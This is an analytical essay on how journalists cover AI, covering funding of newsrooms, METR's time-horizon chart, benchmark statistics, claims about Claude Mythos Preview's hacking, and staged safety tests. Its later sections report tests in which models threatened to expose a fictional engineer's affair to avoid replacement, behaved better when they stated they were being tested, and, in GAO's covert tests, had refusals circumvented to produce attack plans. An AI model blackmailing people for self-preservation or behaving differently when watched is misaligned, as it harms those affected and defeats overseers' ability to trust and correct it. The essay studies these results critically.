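Specialist newsletters have time that other outlets lack, so Mowshowitz can discuss a system card at greater length than any newspaper would print. However, their writers are often close to the people they cover, and few have a separate editor to challenge them. Pachal (2026), in *AI is changing which journalists matter to PR*, reports that public relations teams now measure how often AI tools cite each journalist, and that the scores favour beat reporters over big-name outlets. The influence of newsletters may therefore be growing, and companies may give more attention to specialists, who are better placed to question a claim.

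### Money from companies and from their critics

Some newsrooms also receive money from the companies they cover. MediaJustice, an American advocacy group, reports in *Media Capture* (2026) that nearly every major US publisher now has a licensing deal with at least one AI company. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a $250 million deal with OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and licensed its own content to Amazon.

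MediaJustice argues that such deals make newsrooms depend on the growth of an industry they are supposed to scrutinise. It compares them with the cigarette advertising that made newspapers slow to cover the dangers of smoking in the 1960s. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing an outlet's coverage before and after its deal, ideally alongside similar outlets without one. A publisher can at least take money from one AI company while suing another, as the Times has done.

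OpenAI also gives money to local news. According to Axios, it committed $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits to the American Journalism Project in 2023, then another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits in July 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that it promised $10 million more to a fellowship programme in September, half of it in credits. The three commitments total $28 million, including $13 million in credits for OpenAI's own products.

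Most of this funding pays for newsrooms to use AI, so the more likely risk is that they come to depend on the supplier. In a Swiss survey described in the University of Zurich's *AI journalism*, 75% of journalists had noticed a growing dependence on technology companies. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports. Axios disclosed its own deal with OpenAI at the end of its exclusive and said it has editorial independence.

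The sharpest dispute concerns money from funders tied to AI safety rather than from AI companies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit in the October stories, trains reporters for three months, places them in newsrooms for nine and pays them salaries of $75,000 to $135,000, according to its *Fellowship* page. Manifund's database entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists about $26 million in grants to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with ties to effective altruism and AI safety, supplied 89% of that.

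In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately about who had paid for the story but did not object to the reporting itself. Tarbell had paid the story's reporter, and one of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, a group mentioned in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. The institute's recorded grants to Tarbell come to $150,000, under 1% of the total, but readers should have known about the connection before OpenAI complained.

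The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes the broader case against Tarbell. Its reporters reviewed the work of the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. They give no counts and don't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who were presumably also writing about chatbots and self-harm that year. They also acknowledge that fellows produced some positive stories.

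Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that fellows and their host newsrooms have total autonomy. People at several of the newsrooms confirmed that the fellows answer to the outlet's editors, but declined to discuss it on the record. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate before taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. (Semafor, where he works, had briefly hosted a fellow itself.)

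Tarbell has since moved from salaries to larger grants. It has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027, starting with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for an NPR reporting desk. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell hadn't interfered in its work with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Crosson described two firewalls, one between donors and the centre and one between the centre and the newsrooms. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support but doesn't require it.

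Philanthropic funders differ in the coverage they want. The Pulitzer Center offers nine journalists up to $25,000 each to investigate how AI affects their communities now. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), it accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

### Promotion or alarm

Critics of AI news tend to complain either that it repeats the industry's promotion or that it favours alarm. Bode makes the first complaint, as does Roth (2026) in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, which argues that stories about races between companies or nations obscure the question of what the technology will do to everyone else. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the second, and has documented what she calls an "AI panic", in which coverage of possible extinction crowds out present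 problems. Nielsen, who discussed both complaints for the Reuters Institute in 2024, had heard many computer scientists object in private to relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots".

Nielsen sided mostly with the first group. Besides the source counts, he cited a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" and a Canadian report that found few critical voices in the established press. Most of that research predates the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT. Early work on British headlines about generative AI found that they alternated between promises to solve social problems and warnings of imminent danger.

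The newest evidence supports the second group, at least for North America, where *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports a "cautionary bias" in news narratives. A language model read each article and labeled its treatment of AI as positive, negative or neutral, with the question worded in two different ways.

These findings can all be true. Coverage may have become more negative since 2018, and Tani wrote in 2025 that a dark portrait of the industry had become common. The studies also measure different things, since some count who speaks and others judge an article's tone. A chief executive who warns that AI might end civilisation would count as an industry source in the 2018 study, and the warning could easily get the same article rated negative in the 2026 one.

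Neither kind of count measures accuracy. An article about a model that attacked a real company during a test would probably be counted as negative, however carefully the reporter described the test. An article that repeated the Claude 3 comparison and copied every number correctly would be counted as positive.

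## How benchmark scores and capability charts are reported

Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 with GPT-4 misled readers because it used old GPT-4 scores. A figure from a fair test can also mislead if the story leaves out how often the model succeeded, how uncertain the figure is, or what sort of task the testers chose. The best-known chart in AI is very hard to read correctly without those details.

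### How METR's time-horizon chart works

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, first published its time-horizon chart in March 2025 and has updated it many times since. The chart plots AI models by release date against the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have answers a computer can check. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimated the times for the rest. Each AI model then tries each task several times, passing or failing each time.

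Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so each doubling of the task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by a fixed amount. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

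Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours, and the logarithm of its odds falls by 0.6 with each doubling (β is then about 0.87). At five hours the odds are 1 to 1. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving five hours 2.3 times gives about one hour. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
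| --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |

A reporter could accurately call the same model a five-hour model or a one-hour model, provided the story gave the success rate. The gap between the two figures can be wider for real models. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and a little over one hour for 80%.

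A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How readers and reporters misread it

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, which explains what a time horizon is in METR's chart and what people get wrong about it. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph", a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson quoted before giving his own list of myths about the chart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) recommended the article as "particularly nuanced". AInauten's short digest of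 the article, also titled *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, gets both the chart's format and its subject wrong, describing it as a bar chart of the replication and hacking tasks that a model can solve.

A five-hour horizon refers to five hours of human work, not to how long an AI can work alone. Confusing the two is the first misreading METR addresses on its own page. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish or fail a five-hour task in much less than five hours.

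Two weeks before Huckins's article, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, published his own list of the metric's limits on the METR website. He thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Because the margins were so wide, he saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, the kind of difference that launch-day headlines report.

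Kwa's other warnings concern scope. Using the same method on tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nor does a horizon of some number of hours mean that people can hand over all work shorter than that, because some jobs are worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the invented curve above, 98% success would be reached at about three minutes. (That figure only illustrates the gap. METR says that it has far too few tasks to measure horizons at such high reliability.)

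A news story can describe a chart's scope correctly and then overgeneralize. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (25 February 2026), a web story from the British radio station Coast FM, said the chart assesses the "software development capacities" of AI models. Two sentences later it reported that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR measures the length of software tasks, and nobody knows how to measure whether AI in general is twice as good. Kwa points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that can be automated, since an AI that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways.

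The sentence in the Coast FM story that exaggerated what was growing also understated how fast it had grown recently. Its seven-month doubling time matches METR's average since 2019. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published a month before the story, the horizon had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, down from an earlier estimate of 165 days. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes about 3.3 times as long each year, while one that doubles every 131 days becomes about seven times as long.

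The estimate changed again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. METR had needed new, longer tasks to measure this. In May it had warned that its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. It also tested models on work without a checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a follow-up in MIT Technology Review, describes one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

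Faisal (2026) covered the update for Paktechstan, a small technology site, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The second half of the headline adds that AI "still fails the judgment test", a caveat many headlines would omit. But the first half leaves out the 50% success rate and the fact that the tasks are mainly software. Faisal took the one-week figure from a report in The Information about models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

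A longer feature has room to explain a chart's limits. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes METR's chart as a Rorschach test, in which optimists see general human-level AI close at hand and worriers see the apocalypse. It then takes only a few sentences to tell readers what METR doesn't measure, including how many jobs AI could displace, and that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research.

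### Whether the chart deserves its reputation

Even a story that copied METR's wording perfectly would depend on the quality of the measurement. METR's figures can depend heavily on a few tasks, as its March 2026 analysis shows. The analysis came soon after METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could in principle have seen them in training. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from a few tasks in optimising machine-learning code, which the model happened to do very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's researcher thought the most likely explanation was that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot.

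An outside reanalysis supports Kwa's view that the important result was the long-run slope, not any one model's number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. News stories, however, usually focus on the newest model's horizon.

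Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether the time a task takes humans is a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on the time-horizon chart. This makes the chart's early growth somewhat harder to interpret, but it matters less for the latest models, which passed that range long ago.

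The most damaging criticism is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Transformer, which admits to citing the chart regularly, objects in *Against the METR graph* that no model had passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks. METR largely concedes the general point, writing on its own page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that AI scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

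*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the chart-based time horizons are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. However, he used horizons inferred from a separate index of benchmark scores, not horizons METR had measured. Staff may also ask for things that no model could do, which would lower the success rate at every task length. Naam answers this objection and others in an addendum. Still, a 33-fold gap is too large for the conversion alone to explain, and it is consistent with METR's warnings. The chart is useful for showing the direction of change on well-defined software tasks, but not for estimating how much work AI can take over.

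### The Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks

METR publishes error bars, so journalists who omit them do so by choice, but many other testers don't publish any. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) announced a review in which 42 researchers, including some from Stanford, Yale and the UK AI Security Institute, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods when they compared models. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly.

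The missing statistics matter most when scores are close. On MMLU, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by only 0.4 points. If chance affected each answer to the 16,000 or so questions independently, each score would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so that lead would be weak evidence that one model knew more than the other. Comparing the two models question by question can detect smaller differences. On a benchmark with 500 questions, the margin would be about three points. The difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's Firefox test is large enough to be clear without a significance test.

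Some headlines reported the review as finding that AI "safety tests" are flawed. The Oxford press release gives some basis for this, since its opening sentence refers to tests of "the capabilities and safety" of language models. But the review covered benchmarks in general, many of which have nothing to do with safety. The press release's examples are a logic puzzle, school maths and medical exam questions. A review of benchmarks also can't show whether Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1's safeguards well, or whether a government institute ran its hacking exercises properly.

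The researchers had found that many tests can't support firm conclusions in either direction. A benchmark that demands an awkward answer format, for instance, makes a model look worse than it is, because the model may solve the puzzle but lose the mark for formatting. People overestimate a model when they credit it with a doctor's expertise because it passed a multiple-choice medical exam. A reader of the "safety tests" headline, however, could easily conclude that companies had released dangerous models based on bad tests.

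The press release was more restrained than these headlines, with a title about "weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated". In the health studies, most exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release, but here newsrooms seem to have narrowed the focus to safety themselves. One case can't show how common that is.

### Claims about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company claimed "a leap" in both finding software flaws and turning known flaws into working attacks. The distinction between these skills was easy to miss, and much of the later argument came from people who meant different skills, or even different versions of the model.

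Others soon repeated Anthropic's account of the model as fact. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, states that the model "autonomously identified and exploited" previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, without attributing the claim to Anthropic, which had run the tests. The reported number of flaws also varied. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* said the model could reportedly find and exploit "thousands" of flaws, while Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned of "tens of thousands" of bugs. By mid-May, Axios was also reporting early users' experience that people still had to direct the model and check its findings. By then, both governments and companies wanted access to the model.

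The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and used more measured language. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" over earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. The main improvement was in simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. In a Hacker News discussion, dgavey's *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a commenter quoted important limits of these simulations from the institute's paper, including that no security team was defending the networks and that models lost no points for setting off alarms.

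A newer version of Mythos Preview later did even better, and the trade site The Decoder ran a headline calling it the first AI model to "clear all" of the institute's attack simulations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the model completed the second of the two simulations in only 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60% (95% Wilson interval). The model would probably not have passed by METR's standard of 50% success. Still, every other model had failed all ten attempts, so the result was new, as the headline said.

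Some sceptics reasonably pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found two causes of confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing received a much stronger one. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which could hide a large difference in ability. Newer, harder benchmarks did separate them.

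Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds attacks from flaws, and Epoch judged the improvement on that skill to be large.

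Epoch was much less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, which looks dramatic on a graph. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the increase may reflect more spending on searches. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Nobody had settled the question by having an old model and a new one search the same code with the same budget.

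The claims "Mythos is a huge leap in hacking" and "Mythos is hype" were therefore both too broad. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* handled this better than most. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, and had made an explainer video a few days after the announcement. When critics called the video alarmist, he argued for his original view but put the chance that the capabilities had been overstated at about 50%.

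### Dismissing real gains

METR's chart shows a large rise in time horizons, even though the individual estimates are uncertain. The estimate for one model ran from under two hours to more than 20, and readers who learn this may overcorrect for hype and dismiss the whole chart. But Kwa notes that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Even from three seconds, the rise to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is more than 14,000-fold, and an error of a factor of two or three at either end would still leave a very large increase.

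Another way to dismiss a result is to point to an unrelated failure. In 2025, when METR's chart was new, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked a prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he said the prediction failed even a "sniff test" based on whether models could circle the letter r in "strawberry". His doubt about messy tasks has held up fairly well, given what Naam found inside OpenAI and Google. But the strawberry test was a poor guide to progress on software tasks, where the measured time horizon rose from about an hour to about 12 hours within a year of the first chart.

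In a September 2026 opinion piece in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Is 'superintelligence' near? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that recent hacking incidents came down to poor security. They also objected to the phrase "rogue model" because it shifts responsibility from the company to its product. That objection is fair, and weak security surely helped, but it still matters that more attackers can now exploit it. Epoch's index suggests that models became considerably better at building attacks in 2026, regardless of who is to blame for the attacks that followed.

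People can also accept that a gain is real and disagree about how surprising it was. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February. Mowshowitz thought in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that hacking ability had crossed into something "quite scary". By late June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the dispute over one restricted model mattered less and less because models anybody can download were catching up.

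## How staged safety tests are reported

The disputes over METR's chart and Mythos Preview were about what AI models can do. Tests of how models behave often place them in a fictional scenario with characters and a plot. People remember the plot, and careless reporting can leave them thinking that it happened. In a test that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, published a different kind of staged test, in which its staff posed as ordinary users of four chatbots.

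### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic described the affair scenario in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and others implied that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider "the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals", according to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

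The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and it did so more often than earlier Claude models. But the testers had left it only two options, to blackmail the engineer or to accept its replacement. When they allowed a wider range of actions, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

The widely quoted 84% is the rate at which Claude resorted to blackmail in one version of the scenario, in which the emails stated that the new system was more capable and shared the old one's values. It doesn't measure how often Claude blackmails people in general. Anthropic saw a higher rate when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but the passage reporting these results gives no figure for that version and no number of runs for either.

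### Which conditions reached readers

Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* begins by claiming that a model can blackmail developers "and isn't afraid to use it". The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude Opus 4 had "blackmailed an engineer", and PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its own. The table compares these three with Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* and IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*.

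| Outlet | Conditions in the headline | Conditions in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox Business | None | Fictional company, fabricated emails |
| The Decoder | None | Simulated threats |
| Axios | None | Fictional emails; the model tried milder steps first |
| Ynetnews | None | Fictional company; the testers planted the affair |
| PC Gamer | Anthropic as the source | A test, with emails that implied a replacement |
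| eWeek | None | Fictional engineer; the instruction about goals; the version that the 84% came from |
| IBTimes UK | A test, with Anthropic as the source | Fictional workplace; no ethical alternatives |

All seven articles make clear somewhere that the situation was staged, but only one has the word "test" in its headline. Seven stories are far too few to measure coverage in general.

News stories were less likely to report accurately the details that most affect the result. Quartz reported that Anthropic had prompted the model to consider its next steps, and Ynetnews reported that it had prompted the model to consider its options. The actual instruction was less neutral because it drew the model's attention to its own goals. Fortune (2025) included the instruction and described the test as fictional in its opening lines, so a short news story has room for both.

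Some coverage also confused the blackmail result with Anthropic's separate announcement that it had placed Opus 4 at Level 3 on its four-level risk scale. One technology site attributed this rating to the blackmail result, but Axios explained that the rating was largely about the model's potential to help with nuclear and biological weapons.

The dramatic language came from Anthropic. PC Gamer noted that Anthropic's heading for the passage was "Opportunistic blackmail". Quartz quoted Anthropic's statement that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" in pursuit of goals related to self-preservation. Most headlines kept the idea of self-preservation but omitted "can be made to".

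### What happened to the follow-ups

In June 2025, after the original scenario had attracted what Willison called "a lot of media attention", Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked in a simulated company, where it could read email and act without supervision. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, was not unusual in resorting to blackmail. It did so in 96% of runs of one scenario, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

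Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately closed off the ethical ways for models to achieve their goals, and that it knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. It also reported that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs in which it stated that it was in a test. The difference is some evidence against the view that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although a model's statements about what it believes do not reliably show how it produces its answers.

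The coverage differed mostly in tone. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and that Anthropic had set up the tests to force certain behaviour by limiting the models' choices. VentureBeat wrote that the models did not merely malfunction but "deliberately chose harmful actions". Anthropic had used similar language, writing that models "consistently chose harm over failure".

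In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers concluded that the blackmail came mainly from internet text, including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. To correct this, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents, including stories and discussions of Claude's character, because a document can set out careful thinking about principles at greater length than a chat can. The company reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in the test.

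That improvement is welcome but hard to interpret. By then the scenario had been famous for months, so a newer model could have been trained on descriptions of it. If models recognise the test and behave better as a result, a score of zero is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real office than it seems.

Nobody appears to have counted how many readers the follow-ups reached. Technology and business outlets covered both, but the 2025 story also ran in places such as Ynetnews and PC Gamer, whose readers may not follow AI research. One later headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), fairly summarizes the cause, but someone who saw only that headline wouldn't learn that newer models had stopped behaving this way.

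### The argument over motives

Critics object both to the scenarios and to the words people use to describe them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system would covertly pursue goals that its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master language. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which does safety testing itself. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdote and lacked a strong theory. They want research on scheming to continue but avoid those mistakes.

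The complaint about anecdotes only partly fits the blackmail test, because Anthropic ran the scenario repeatedly and reported a rate. The complaint about theory is harder to answer. The 84% rate comes from an invented company where the model had two options. Using it to predict what would happen in a real company requires knowing how often real deployments resemble the scenario, and how the rate changes as the resemblance weakens. Without that information, the figure has very little predictive value, even though it seems precise.

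The word "blackmail" seems fair, since the model's message made a threat that depended on what the engineer did next. "To avoid being shut down" is a claim about purpose and needs more evidence. The blackmail rate rose when the replacement had different values, which is what one would expect if the model were pursuing goals. One would also expect this if the model were completing a familiar story, because that change gives the cornered AI in the story a better motive. "Isn't afraid" is a claim about feelings, and the test provides no evidence for it.

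The Next Web (2026) took Anthropic's explanation as support for the story-completing view. On this reading, the model had learned a pattern from fiction about cornered AIs and the test matched it, so nothing as mysterious as real goals was involved. This is plausible but less reassuring than it sounds, because if a company gives a model access to its email and the model imitates a villain, the engineer receives the same message whether or not the model wanted anything.

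The case for such tests is roughly that testers want to find dangerous tendencies in a fictional office before customers find them in a real one. After testing 16 models, Anthropic concluded that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent the behaviour. The experiment supports that claim, which is narrower than "AI will blackmail you".

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The test did come up in Congress. The remark doesn't make the result false, but it weakens the complaint that reporters sensationalised a dry technical finding, since Anthropic's staff chose the affair and the threatened engineer partly because people would repeat them.

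### Whether alarming coverage punishes disclosure

An article in Fortune raised the question of whether alarming headlines hurt the companies that publish bad results. A company that never runs a blackmail test, or runs one and doesn't publish the results, gives reporters nothing to write about. In May 2025 the headlines were about Claude, and readers had no way to learn that Google's model would resort to blackmail at the same rate until Anthropic tested it a month later. A competitor could reasonably conclude that a shorter system card was safer for business.

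Anthropic's conduct doesn't support the worry that such coverage discourages disclosure. It published the 16-model study soon after the first wave of headlines and the explanation a year later, and its 2026 system cards still include unflattering results. However, Anthropic is a poor test. It presents itself as the company that takes AI risk seriously, and at least one of its researchers wanted the attention, so it may gain from coverage that would hurt another developer. Comparing what its competitors disclosed before and after episodes like this one would provide better evidence, but no such comparison seems to exist.

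Reporters can reduce the penalty without understating the result. In May 2025, they could have accurately explained in one sentence that the developer ran the test and published the result voluntarily, and that other companies' models were untested. This would have changed what many readers concluded about Claude.

### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Chatbot companies had no such choice about disclosure when GAO tested their products. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the agency to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

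All four platforms gave the investigators material that they should have withheld. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, each test produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. In every case the requests triggered safeguards such as refusals, text removal or account suspension, but the investigators managed to "circumvent" them. GAO didn't reveal which platform produced which plan, so all four companies shared the bad publicity.

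Several outlets preferred the word "failed". Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) reported that guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from getting detailed plans. That is accurate, because safeguards are meant to stop people who try to get past them. In Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the shorter phrase "guardrails fail" could suggest that the guardrails never worked, but "tricked" implies some resistance, and the article reports that every chatbot refused at first.

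Other wording was further from the findings:

| Source | Wording | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* | The platforms did so "when asked to" | The chatbots complied at once |
| Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* | "Caught" the chatbots "planning" | The chatbots acted on their own initiative |
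| Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* | "Can plan attacks" | The test was mainly about ability, not safeguards |

The CBS headline is the most misleading because it contradicts the finding that every platform's safeguards responded. CBS was using an Associated Press story by Mascaro (2026), which had the more careful headline *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. That story mentions the refusals only well down the page, where an editor skimming for a headline might miss them. Meyer (2026) also presented the investigators as the ones who acted, in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. In the trade press, the headline of FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) mentioned both the test and GAO as the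 source.

GAO's summary page may have contributed to the confusion. Its "Fast Facts" section, which readers see first, states that the investigators' prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks". The prompts produced plans, and nobody carried out an attack. That section also doesn't mention the safeguards. The "Highlights" section further down describes the refusals and how investigators got past them.

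Readers who saw the plans described only as "viable" would also have missed the errors in some of them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. But Mascaro reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that in another case high walls would have hidden the targets. GAO evidently thought the plans were workable despite such errors.

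How much danger the chatbots added is a separate question. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but the platforms had combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. The companies objected that there was no control group of people trying to make the same plans with a search engine. This is fair, because without that comparison the time saved is a judgment rather than a measurement. But it doesn't excuse the safeguards' failure, since the companies had built them to withhold this material whether or not it was available elsewhere.

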